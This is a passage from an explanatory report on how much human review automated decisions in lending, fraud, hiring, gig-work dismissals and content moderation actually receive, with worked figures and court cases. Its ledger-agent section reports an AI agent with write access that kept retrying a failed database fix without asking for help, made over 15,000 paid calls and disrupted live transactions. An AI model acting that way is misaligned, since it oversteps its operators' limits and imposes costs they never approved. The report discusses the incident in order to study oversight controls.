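If the bank removes the staff, it makes 7,000 loans instead of 7,030. The outcome stays the same for 9,970 applicants, or 99.7%. A manager might conclude that the staff add nothing, while a critic might conclude that they rubber-stamp the software. The 1% figure supports neither conclusion, because it would look the same in all of these situations:

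| Situation | Share of the 30 who repay | Share of the other 2,970 who would have repaid |
|---|---|---|
| The score is good, and staff find its rare mistakes | 97% | 70% |
| The score is good, and staff reverse refusals at random | 70% | 70% |
| The score rejects many good borrowers, and staff find only a few | 97% | 93% |

In the top row, the staff's reversals earn the bank about €11,000 a month before subtracting their wages. In the middle row, the reversals cost the bank €25,500 a month, so it would do better without them. In the bottom row, the reversals again earn €11,000, but the bank gives up about €550,000 a month by refusing people who would have been profitable customers. To reduce that loss, the bank should lower the cut-off or buy a better score, as removing the staff would not help.

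The bank can't easily tell which row describes it. It never sees whether the 2,970 would have repaid, because it didn't lend to them. It eventually sees whether the 30 repay, but that is a small group. At a true repayment rate of 90%, just above break-even, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 24 to 30 repayments.

One remedy is for the bank to lend to a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. With 100 such loans and a repayment rate of 70%, the experiment would cost the bank €85,000. That is a lot for a test whose most likely result may be that the score works, but it is much less than the possible loss in the bottom row. Without a test like this, the bank doesn't know whether its staff or its score is right when they disagree.

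A bank that lets refusals stand in 99% of cases below the cut-off would probably be drawing strongly on the score in the CJEU's sense, whether or not the score is accurate.

### Alerts that freeze accounts

A bank can take a day to review a loan application, but a stolen payment may be gone in seconds. EU law requires instant euro transfers to arrive within ten seconds, and a thief can then move the money through several more accounts before an analyst has opened the alert. Banks therefore let software decline or hold payments without waiting for human review. This shortage of time is the strongest argument for automatic action in finance, and it applies even when a human would judge the payment better.

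The same argument doesn't justify everything a bank might do after an alert. Suppose a bank processes a million payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its software stops 160 of these and, by mistake, 0.1% of the honest ones, or about 1,000. Because honest payments are so much more common, only 14% of the stopped payments are fraudulent.

If the average fraud is £1,500, stopping the 160 saves £240,000. An hour's delay might cost each honest customer £5 in inconvenience, or £5,000 in total, so a short hold is clearly worthwhile. If the bank instead freezes the whole account for ten days, and each honest customer loses £400 through missed rent and bounced bills, the total cost is £400,000, well above the saving. A freeze can prevent further thefts that a hold on one payment would miss, but a bank could get much of that benefit by blocking new payees while still allowing payments for rent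 and groceries.

Reviewing the 1,160 alerts at five minutes each takes about 97 hours, or roughly a day's work for thirteen people. At the bus company clerk's rate, that costs about £3,500, which is little compared with the harm from a long freeze. So the bank can stop the payment automatically and still have a person decide within hours what happens next. Since October 2024, British law has allowed payment firms with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud to delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days while they investigate.

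Bank of America gave its software a much larger role. In July 2022 two US regulators fined it $225 million over its handling of prepaid cards that carried unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which imposed $100 million of the total, found that the bank had replaced proper investigations with a faulty automated fraud filter in autumn 2020. When cardholders reported transactions they hadn't made, the bank used the filter's flags to reject their claims and freeze their accounts, so someone who reported a theft could lose access to the rest of her benefits. The bank had reason to act quickly because benefit fraud was a serious problem at the time, but it had less reason to skip investigating the reported thefts, which had already happened.

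In a money-laundering alert the customer is the suspect, whereas in payment fraud she is often the victim. The software looks for patterns over weeks or months, such as a run of cash deposits just under a reporting limit, and an investigator can usually take a day to read the file. Yet a bank has a financial reason to close the account without much inquiry, because missing a launderer could bring a large fine, while losing an honest customer costs it only a little income. Most of the harm from a wrongful closure falls on people outside the bank, as it did with the blocked suppliers.

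An appeal may also help little. In Britain it can be a crime for bank staff to tell a customer that they have reported her to the authorities, since a real launderer could use the warning to move the money. An honest customer then has to appeal without being told what she is suspected of. Because she can correct so little afterwards, the review before the closure matters more.

### Investment advice as an order

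A lender needs a rule to turn a credit score into a refusal, but investment advice such as "buy $900 of this fund" is already worded almost like an order. If a brokerage connects an adviser program to its trading API, software can make the purchase as soon as it has extracted the fund's name and the amount.

Researchers usually judge AI investment advice by its returns or by how closely it matches a reference portfolio. Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, instead tested whether a broker could properly carry it out. They fixed the client's holdings, cash and permitted investments in advance, and wrote ordinary code to check each recommendation against explicit rules. A recommendation fails if, for example, it spends more cash than the client has, buys something off the permitted list or relies on a fact that isn't in the scenario.

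Some of the rules concern fees. In their main example the broker charges $2.50 for every $1,000 of an order, counting any part of $1,000 as a full one. The fee for an order of *a* dollars is therefore

$$f(a) = \left\lceil \frac{a}{1000} \right\rceil \times 2.50$$

Splitting a $900 order into two $450 orders would raise the fee from $2.50 to $5, so the code rejects the split. It also rejects any order under $250, because the $2.50 fee would exceed 1% of the purchase.

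The researchers scored each adviser separately on validity, stability across repeated runs and agreement with a reference policy. They first tested five artificial advisers, four with deliberate faults, on 120 scenarios, with five runs of each. The adviser built to agree with the reference while splitting its orders scored 0.94 on agreement, slightly higher than the adviser that followed every rule, but only 58% of its runs were valid. A person who checked its choice of investments against the firm's preferred list would have approved many orders that broke the rules.

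They then gave 24 difficult scenarios, three times each, to two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

| What the model received | GPT-5.5, valid runs | Opus 4.8, valid runs |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request | 60% | 53% |
| The rules in words | 58% | 57% |
| The fee arithmetic already worked out | 100% | 99% |

Explaining the rules to the models hardly helped, but doing the sums for them removed almost every error. Barbieri and colleagues conclude that the models failed at computation, not judgement. The scenarios made that result more likely, since the researchers built them around fee boundaries and gave the models no calculator or other tools. The two models' failures would also affect a client differently. GPT-5.5 proposed split or undersized orders, which a broker could have executed. When Opus 4.8 failed, it mostly gave no amounts, so there was nothing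 to execute in 30 of its 72 plain-request runs.

The fee errors involved small sums, often $2.50, but the same kind of check can catch more expensive mistakes. In one scenario, buying the company with the highest quality score would have raised the client's holdings in its sector from 23% to 30.7% of the portfolio. The code chose a slightly lower-rated company in a new sector instead. Someone reading only the recommendation might well have approved the first company, because the problem came from what the client already owned.

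A valid order can still be bad advice, because the audit doesn't establish whether, for instance, the client should be investing at all or will need the money for a deposit next year. A brokerage could leave the arithmetic to code and have its staff consider those questions.

### The ledger agent

An agent can also act on its own suggestions without a separate order. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security firm, describes companies moving over the past year from advisory tools to agents that carry out whole tasks. Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) takes its title from one of the report's cases, and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) recounts the details.

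A global financial-services company had an agent find entries in its accounting ledger that didn't match and work out why. An accountant doing this job might send a colleague a list of proposed corrections, but the agent had read and write access to the company's internal billing databases.

The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it used on the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record without asking for help, and in under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, costing about $50,000. It also disrupted live business transactions, with no attacker involved.

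The agent altered the company's billing databases and ran up a bill, and these two harms call for different controls. Without write access, it could not have altered the databases, but it could still have run up the bill, because reading a record and asking a model what to do with it also cost money. A spending limit would have contained the bill but might not have stopped a damaging change on the first attempt. On the reported figures, each call cost about $3.30 and the agent made at least four a second, so a $500 limit would have halted it after about 150 calls, in less than forty seconds. A person watching a cost dashboard would have needed to notice the problem, understand it and find the right switch within that time.

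## Hiring and workforce software that rejects or dismisses

Unlike a bank that refuses loans by score, an employer can reject applicants by score without choosing a cut-off, because a recruiter with a long ranked list usually stops reading before the end.

### From application to rejection email

Large employers collect applications in an *applicant tracking system*, software that stores each application and moves it through the stages of hiring. Suppose the bus company decides it needs a full-time invoice clerk after all, advertises the post, and receives 400 applications.

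| Step | What the software does | How the recruiter can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Copies each CV into fields such as employer, dates and skills | Open the original file |
| Knockout questions | Disqualifies the 100 people who give a wrong answer to a fixed question, such as "Do you have two years' experience with invoices?" | Change the questions, or look through the disqualified applications |
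| Match score | Compares the skills in each CV with those in the advert | Switch the score off or ignore it |
| Ranking | Lists the remaining 300 people with the highest scores at the top | Sort the list another way, or read further down |
| Automatic status change | Marks everyone else "not selected" once she fills the post | Require her own confirmation first |
| Rejection email | Sends a standard message when the status changes | Hold the message back |

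The recruiter reads the top 30 applications and hires one person. The other 399 applicants get a rejection email. Nobody at the company opened 370 of their applications, because 100 failed a knockout question and 270 ranked below thirtieth place. The recruiter could have stepped in at every stage but didn't have to, and those 370 rejections went ahead by default. In Baum and Laux's terms, she was in the loop for the hire but only on the loop for those rejections.

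A mistake in an early step carries through to later ones. If the software misreads the dates in a two-column CV, it may record an applicant's six years of experience as six months. She then gets a low score and ranks 200th, so the recruiter won't open her original CV and notice the error.

Knockout questions are crude, since someone with 23 months' experience fails a question that asks for two years. But the employer wrote them and can read and change them. A match score is harder to check. Workday, a Californian company that sells personnel software, makes one such tool, called Candidate Skills Match. According to Workday's description, included in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the tool extracts skills from the job advert and the application, then grades the match as strong, good, fair or low.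 It can also report that it could not score an applicant. A recruiter who opens only the "strong" and "good" applications would miss that applicant, however well qualified.

### How a ranking rejects people

Suppose 60 of the 300 ranked applicants could do the job well, and the software puts 15 of them in the top 30, which the recruiter reads. Reading all 300 at two minutes each would take her ten hours. Without the ranking, she might have read the first 30 to arrive, and only about six of those would have been good. So the ranking helps the company and gives good applicants as a group a better chance than arrival order would.

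It can still disadvantage some of them. Say half of the 300 are over forty, and their scores average 57 while the younger half average 60. If the scores in each half follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the recruiter will see roughly these numbers:

| Applications she reads | Under forty | Over forty |
|---|---|---|
| Top 150 | 84 | 66 |
| Top 30 | 19 | 11 |
| Top 10 | 7 | 3 |

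Nobody would notice a three-point gap between two CVs' scores, but the gap matters more when the recruiter reads fewer CVs. An employer that gives its recruiter less reading time can therefore make the outcome more unequal without changing the model.

A shared ranking also makes an applicant who is screened out by one employer more likely to be screened out by others. If each application has a one-in-ten chance of being read by a recruiter, and someone applies to 100 employers that screen independently, the chance that no recruiter reads any of his applications is about 1 in 38,000. But if all 100 use the same software and it marks him down each time for the same reason, he may never reach a recruiter.

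### Mobley v. Workday: the allegations

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that something similar happened to him. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers that had rejected him, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

His allegations appear in the same court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley, who has a degree in finance, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. One job was at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, where he was already doing very similar work as a contractor. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He also pointed to Workday's website, which advertised software that could save time by "automatically dispositioning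 or moving candidates forward". In recruitment, dispositioning a candidate means recording the outcome of their application, often a rejection.

A rejection in the middle of the night, 55 minutes after the candidate applied, suggests that nobody read the application. The timing doesn't show whether the email was triggered by an AI score or by a wrong answer to a knockout question that Unum had written. Either could have done it.

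Workday denies the allegations. The company says its AI recruiting tools make no hiring decisions and look only at qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday told HR Dive that its customers keep full control.

### Whether the vendor is an agent

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin decided which of Mobley's claims could go ahead. At that stage a US judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Lin made no finding about what the software had done.

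The federal laws Mobley relied on cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In her 2024 order, Lin held that a vendor can be an agent when employers give it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this, and she saw no legal difference between handing the work to people and handing it to software.

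To test Workday's argument that it was only a software vendor, Lin imagined a vendor whose tool secretly screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The employers using it wouldn't know, so they couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, and if the vendor wasn't their agent, nobody would be. The SCHUFA judgment closed a similar gap between the company that produces a score and the company that uses it.

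Lin didn't extend this to all software. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty, the company that made the spreadsheet software is not an agent, because its program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. By the same reasoning, a vendor probably isn't responsible for a knockout question that the employer wrote, but may be responsible for a match score that its own model produced. A rejected applicant usually can't tell which of the two led to the rejection.

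Lin dismissed other parts of the case. Mobley had not shown that Workday found workers for employers, so the company didn't count as an employment agency, and he had not alleged facts suggesting that it meant to discriminate. Lin let his claims of *disparate impact* proceed. These concern practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, whatever their purpose.

### Who can join the case

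In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other people to join the age claim. It covers applicants aged forty or over who have used Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday replied that nobody could qualify because it makes no recommendations.

In a 2025 order, Lin rejected that argument based on Workday's own account of Candidate Skills Match. An applicant the tool graded "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, as long as the employer received the grade. This would be true even if the software could not reject anyone by itself, because Mobley's theory is that it took part in the decision. Giving the employer the final say therefore doesn't by itself protect the vendor from this kind of claim.

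Workday told the court that 1.1 billion applications had ended in rejection on its platform during the period, and warned that hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin answered that the definition would exclude many of them, and that an allegation of widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, points out that the standard for preliminary approval is low and that the court examines the evidence more closely later. In July 2025, Lin extended the group to people scored or screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

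The plaintiffs may get little help from the federal government. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley earlier in the case, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement.

### The 2026 rulings

Workday next argued that only employees, not job applicants, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country had taken that view. Lin disagreed on 6 March 2026 and let the age claim continue (HR Dive, 2026). She dismissed the claims under California law and one woman's disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them.

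Most of the rewritten claims survived on 22 June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that California law can apply to applicants in other states because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its Californian headquarters. Lin also held that Workday was responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable. The woman with the disability claim, who has asthma and has survived cancer, could now argue that the software detected signs of illness such as medical leave. Lin removed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without asking permission, and she did not decide whether it had merit. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the case was over.

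By November more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs were also asking to represent nationwide classes of applicants on grounds of race, sex, age and disability. In two filings on 10 November, Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the age group (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. As of December 2026, no court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

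### What the evidence could show

Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. Its most interesting argument is that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from the nearly 500 that hadn't.

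That weakens any inference from the number of rejections, since the tools can't have caused rejections at companies that weren't using them. But rejection is so common that a comparison like this could easily miss a real effect. If an applicant would get interviews at 5% of employers without the tool and at 3% with it, she would lose two-fifths of her interviews because of the tool. Across 112 employers, she would expect three or four interviews instead of five or six, and chance alone often produces a difference that small.

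A better test would compare the grades that equally qualified people of different ages received for the same jobs. Graduation years might stand in for age, as Lin thought they often could when she considered how to identify people to notify about the case. Workday has tested its own tools and says publicly that its testing is rigorous, but the plaintiffs can't use its bias-testing data. A magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that legal privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*.

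### How common rejection without review is

According to Workday's comparison, fewer than one in five of the roughly 600 employers to which the plaintiffs had applied had switched on any of these features. This is only a rough guide to how many employers use them, because these employers aren't a random sample. Even an employer that switches on grading may still read every application.

The figure for AI use in general is much higher. More than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to numerous surveys cited in a Reuters report in Claims Journal, but that figure doesn't measure how many let software reject people without review. A 2021 survey by Harvard Business School and Accenture addressed rejection more directly. It covered more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, and 88% agreed that their hiring process screened out qualified, highly skilled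 candidates who didn't match the exact criteria in the job description. These were executives' impressions, however, and recruiters can apply criteria too strictly without any software.

The wording of a survey matters here. If a researcher asked the bus company's recruiter whether her software rejects applicants on its own, she might honestly say that it only ranks them. A better question would be what share of the rejected applications somebody had opened. Many employers could answer that from their system's logs. At the bus company, somebody had opened 29 of the 399 rejected applications.

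The company could also check which good applicants it is missing by having the recruiter read 20 of the 270 unread applications, chosen at random. This would take her forty minutes, and on the figures above she would expect to find about three people who could do the job well. If she found ten, the ranking would be worse than she thought.

### Uber and Ola drivers

A dismissed worker loses an income she already depends on, while a rejected applicant loses a chance of a job. The company also usually has time to hear the worker's side before the dismissal becomes final, even if it has to suspend her account at once.

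On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers, supported by a British union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, relied partly on Article 22 of the GDPR, the provision at issue in the SCHUFA case.

Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged suspected fraud. The company said that the software only raised the suspicion, and that specialists on its risk team then investigated, two of whom had to agree before a driver lost his account. A lower court accepted this explanation in 2021.

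The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. The drivers had no chance to put their case to the staff deciding it, who worked remotely from an office in Kraków. Uber also hadn't explained what qualifications or knowledge those staff had. The company disagreed with the ruling and maintained that its staff had meaningfully reviewed the decisions.

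Uber had described a procedure, but the judges wanted evidence of what the reviewers contributed. They did not need to find that nobody had looked at the files. Uber's case would have been more persuasive with a record of which trips the reviewers examined, what the driver said in reply, and how often the team cleared someone the software had flagged.

The value of requiring two people to agree depends on whether they judge separately. If each reviewer misses 20% of wrongful flags and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4%, but if the second follows the first, both will miss 20%. Two people who read the same fraud report and never hear from the driver are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

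The Ola case concerned access to data more than dismissal. Ola's software gave each driver a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, and the appeal court held that drivers were entitled to an explanation of how these worked. The system also automatically deducted pay for trips it marked invalid, which can cost a driver a good deal of money even if he keeps his account. In 2021 the lower court had already treated these deductions as automated decisions.

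### Amazon's termination notices

Amazon's system at a warehouse in Baltimore tracked each worker's productivity rate and automatically generated warnings and termination notices without input from supervisors. A lawyer for Amazon described the system in a letter written during a dispute over one worker's dismissal. The Verge, a technology news site, published the letter and other documents from the case in April 2019. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at the warehouse for low productivity between August 2017 and September 2018.

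Amazon denied that an automatic system dismissed employees. It said that it would never dismiss anyone without first offering support, including coaching and further training, and that supervisors could override the process.

The lawyer's letter and the company's reply can both be accurate. Software may write the notice and a supervisor may still be able to cancel it, which would put the supervisor on the loop. How much this protected workers depends on how often supervisors cancelled notices and whether they asked why someone's rate had fallen. A jammed conveyor or an illness might slow a worker, and a count of items per hour wouldn't distinguish either from a lack of effort.

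Supervisors may also find it safest to let a notice stand, just as the invoice clerk may find it safest to leave payments on hold. Amazon could counter this by letting the software raise a concern but requiring a manager to write the notice and give reasons. The number of dismissals was low enough to make this practical. Three hundred in about thirteen months is roughly one per working day, so spending an hour on each would have taken about an hour of management time a day across the whole warehouse.

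## Content moderation that enforces and hears appeals automatically

A manager could have looked into every dismissal at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, but social networks handle far more cases. In February 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, received more than seven million appeals against the removal of posts as hate speech, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). Reviewing each appeal for two minutes would have taken about 1,400 people working full time that month, and these appeals concerned only one of Meta's rules.

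The Oversight Board is a panel of outside experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. It reports that machines now make most such decisions, mainly by scoring new posts and matching images against ones people have already judged.

### Score bands

A moderation *classifier* is a model that gives each post a score for how likely it is to break a rule. The platform divides the scores into bands and attaches an action to each. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day:

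| Score | What happens | Posts | Posts that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | Software removes the post | 2,000 | 1,940 |
| 0.60 to 0.95 | A person decides | 3,000 | 2,300 |
| Below 0.60 | The post stays up | 995,000 | 1,500 |

The software wrongly removes 60 posts a day. If the platform lowers the threshold for removal from 0.95 to 0.80, the software also removes 1,200 posts a day that would have gone to reviewers. Of these, 1,050 break the rule and 150 don't. Automatic removals rise by 60%, but wrongful ones rise from 60 to 210. The change also cuts the reviewers' work by 40%, so a manager may be reluctant to reverse it.

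In 2023, Meta temporarily lowered its thresholds for automatically removing content from Israel and Gaza under four of its policies. The Oversight Board acknowledges that this reduced the risk of missing harmful posts, but says it also led to drastic removal of harmless ones. In the Al-Shifa Hospital case, a classifier score led to the removal of footage of a strike in Gaza and then to the rejection of the user's appeal, with no human review at either stage.

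A platform can also send more posts to human reviewers. A classifier trained to find nudity once removed a Brazilian Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer, although Meta's rules allow nudity for medical purposes and the image had "Breast Cancer" written on it in Portuguese. Meta then improved its detection of clues like this text. Over 30 days in early 2023, the improvement helped send 2,500 more posts to reviewers instead of removing them automatically.

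### Matching banks

A *matching bank* applies a decision that someone has already made. When reviewers decide that an image breaks a rule, software converts it into a *hash*, a string of data that serves as a fingerprint, and stores the hash in the bank. It then compares other images with the stored hashes and acts on any match. Meta can set a bank to delete matching posts, put a warning screen over them or leave them alone. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search existing posts.

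This works well for images that are unacceptable wherever they appear, such as known pictures of child abuse. The software can remove every copy at once, without anyone having to look at the picture again. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a US digital rights group, inferred from the summary of the cartoon case below that the bank involved finds copies of known images, not new violations. So the software doesn't have to judge unfamiliar pictures, but it repeats any mistake the reviewers made. It can also make mistakes when the same image has different meanings in different posts, for example when one person praises an attack and another reports on it.

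### The Colombian police cartoon

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns a cartoon that a Facebook user in Colombia posted as a comment in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. The cartoon imitated the crest of the National Police and showed three officers beating a person on the ground.

Meta's software removed the comment in January 2022, 16 months after it was posted, when it had only three views. The image matched one that a reviewer had mistakenly added to a bank for criminal organisations, although Meta says two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, which bans incitement to violence. It later accepted that both decisions were wrong.

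The software had removed other copies too. Users appealed against 215 of these removals and won 210 (98%). Each successful appeal restored one post but left the image in the bank, so the next copy would still match. Tribunal rulings had the same limited effect on Robodebt, where the department corrected individual debts but kept its method.

Meta did have a system for noticing this, and the number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to its engineers at about the time the comment disappeared. But when the Board raised the case a month later, nobody had reviewed the image or taken it out of the bank. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the people whose job that was. Meta then reversed the remaining removals, along with any penalties on the users' accounts.

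The Board learned how many posts the bank had removed, but Meta barred it from publishing the number. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the 215 appeals covered most of the removals or only a small fraction.

Meta's June 2023 update to *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes several changes, some already in use and others still spreading between teams. The most useful is probably an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, if they are a reasonable share of all appeals, so that someone can review the image again. Meta gives no exact figures, but a breaker set to trip after ten appeals, at least half of them successful, would almost certainly have paused action on the cartoon at the tenth of its 215 appeals.

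Staff can also move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which prevents later removals. For some established banks, teams pull out items with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review. Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that the rates could mislead because a later step may correct an earlier mistake. That is reasonable for individual posts, but in the cartoon case the later step corrected 210 posts and left the error in the bank.

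A circuit breaker also works only if appeals have a real chance of success. If the software that removed a post also decides the appeal, it will usually reach the same decision, and the breaker won't trip no matter how bad the original entry was. Having people decide even a random sample of appeals would keep the breaker working.

### From posts to accounts

When Meta removes a post, it may also record a *strike* against the account. The first strike usually brings only a warning, but later ones bring restrictions, and Meta disables accounts that reach a set number of strikes. Strikes expire after a year. Under a separate rule, Meta can disable an account after a single severe violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes both routes.

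Small errors can add up on the strikes route. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people post. At a rate just under 0.1%, a news page that posts 5,000 items a year would lose almost five by mistake on average. Not every removal brings a strike, but a page that covers a war could well lose more posts than average. Errors can also come in bursts. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals.

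On the other route, one mistake is enough to end an account. McConnell, who sits on the Board, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, and accepts that many of them deserve it. Nobody could check that many cases in advance, so the appeal is the most practical place for a person to look at an account.

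### Meta's 2026 changes

Meta (2026) announced in March 2026 that it would hand more enforcement to advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to deploy each system only once it consistently outperformed current methods. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Automation would spare reviewers some of the repetitive review of graphic images. None of the tests Meta described covered appeals.

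Meta said that people would keep "a key role" in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. That could mean that a person decides every appeal, but it could also mean that people decide only the difficult ones, or that experts check samples of the software's decisions. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) describes the same plan as giving AI more power to judge accounts and handle appeals.

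According to RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*, Reuters had reported the week before the announcement that Meta might cut 20% or more of its staff, and a company spokesperson called the report speculative. Months later, Meta laid off thousands of people, including some who had judged accounts and appeals, The Next Web reports.

In June the Oversight Board published its first decision on a disabled account. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had twice posted a picture of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that Meta was right to ban him permanently, but found that Meta had acted far too late. Meta reviewed the threats only because the journalist knew people who worked there. After her first complaint, it removed a post that insulted her but didn't act on the threats, which it found after her second complaint. An escalation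 to internal teams had failed to stop two death threats, which is a reason not to assume that human review would have got other cases right.

The Oversight Board also criticised the gap between Instagram's penalties. Before a permanent ban, Meta only stops users from broadcasting live, which many never do. The Board suggests a temporary read-only mode instead. Like a short hold on a payment, this would give someone time to examine the case before the user loses the account permanently.

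### Appeals that nobody seems to read

The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on the case, many from people who had lost accounts. Some said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, and many suspected that no person had been involved. The Board calls these experiences anecdotal, and some of the complaints may come from people Meta banned for good reason. Still, it's hard to see how a person could have read an appeal that Meta rejected within moments.

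The Board objects to running a decision through the same automated process again with the same inputs. An automated appeal could be more useful if it considered new information, such as the user's explanation. Meta already collects some of these explanations. In its 2024 paper, the Board reported that eight in ten people who appealed against hate speech removals chose to add context, and a third of those said their post was a joke.

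Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and have nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for fraud and deception. The Next Web, drawing on the New York Times, reports that she appealed, and that a week later Meta refused and told her she could not ask for another review. The article calls the appeal automated, but the timing alone doesn't establish that, because a week is long enough for someone to have read it.

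After hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, Meta banned the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted the material, a classifier could have identified it correctly and Meta would still have banned the wrong person. To discover this, someone would have had to check who had logged in as well as the images. Rodney sent identity documents and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

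According to The Next Web, Meta replied that its new tools find 10% more violations than its staff, with 13% fewer mistakes. It added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those five bans are not evidence against the new tools. But Meta's figures compare only the accuracy of moderation, and the users also complained that nobody had heard their appeals.

A lower error rate can still mean more mistakes in total if the tools handle more cases. Suppose staff disable 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly. By Meta's percentages, the new tools would disable 1,077 accounts when reviewing the same cases, 87 of them wrongly. If Meta then used the tools on ten times as many cases, they would wrongly disable 870. The platform may well be safer overall, but more honest users will need to appeal, and fewer staff will be available to hear those appeals.

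### What "automated" means in the EU's figures

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give a reason when they restrict someone's content or account, and to send a record of the decision to a public database. In September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion of these records from the previous 180 days, submitted by 367 platforms. It listed 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

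The European Commission's *API and Schema* explains that each record has two entries about automation. One is for whether software detected the content, and the other is for whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. If software finds a post and a person removes it, only the detection is automated. The 43% refers only to decisions. It is also a poor guide to social media because, according to Maynard, Google Shopping accounts for a large majority of the records, and almost all of its records concern product listings.

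The platforms fill in both entries themselves. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the summary reports that eight large social media platforms must publish with 630 million records they submitted for the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Decisions in the database | The platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | A broadly similar share |
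| Facebook and Instagram | None fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
| Pinterest | 99% partially automated | Very high levels of full automation |

X marked almost all its decisions as not automated. The researchers consider this implausible, since X had usually acted on the day the content appeared.

Platforms may count automated decisions differently. In the cartoon case, a reviewer judged the image once and software removed the copies. One company might record each removal as fully automated because nobody looked at that post, while another might call it partially automated because a person had put the image in the bank. The database alone is not enough to conclude that people review more decisions at Facebook than at TikTok.

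The platforms' reports also include measures of how well their automated systems work. Facebook reported 1.00 for accuracy, 0.96 for precision and 0.52 for recall. *Precision* is the share of removals that were correct, and *recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software found. When nearly all posts are harmless, software can have almost perfect accuracy by leaving them alone, even if it misses about half of the posts that break the rules. Suppose 1,000 out of a million posts break the rules, and the software removes 520 of them along with 22 harmless posts. Its precision is 96% and its recall is 52%, but its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 1.00.

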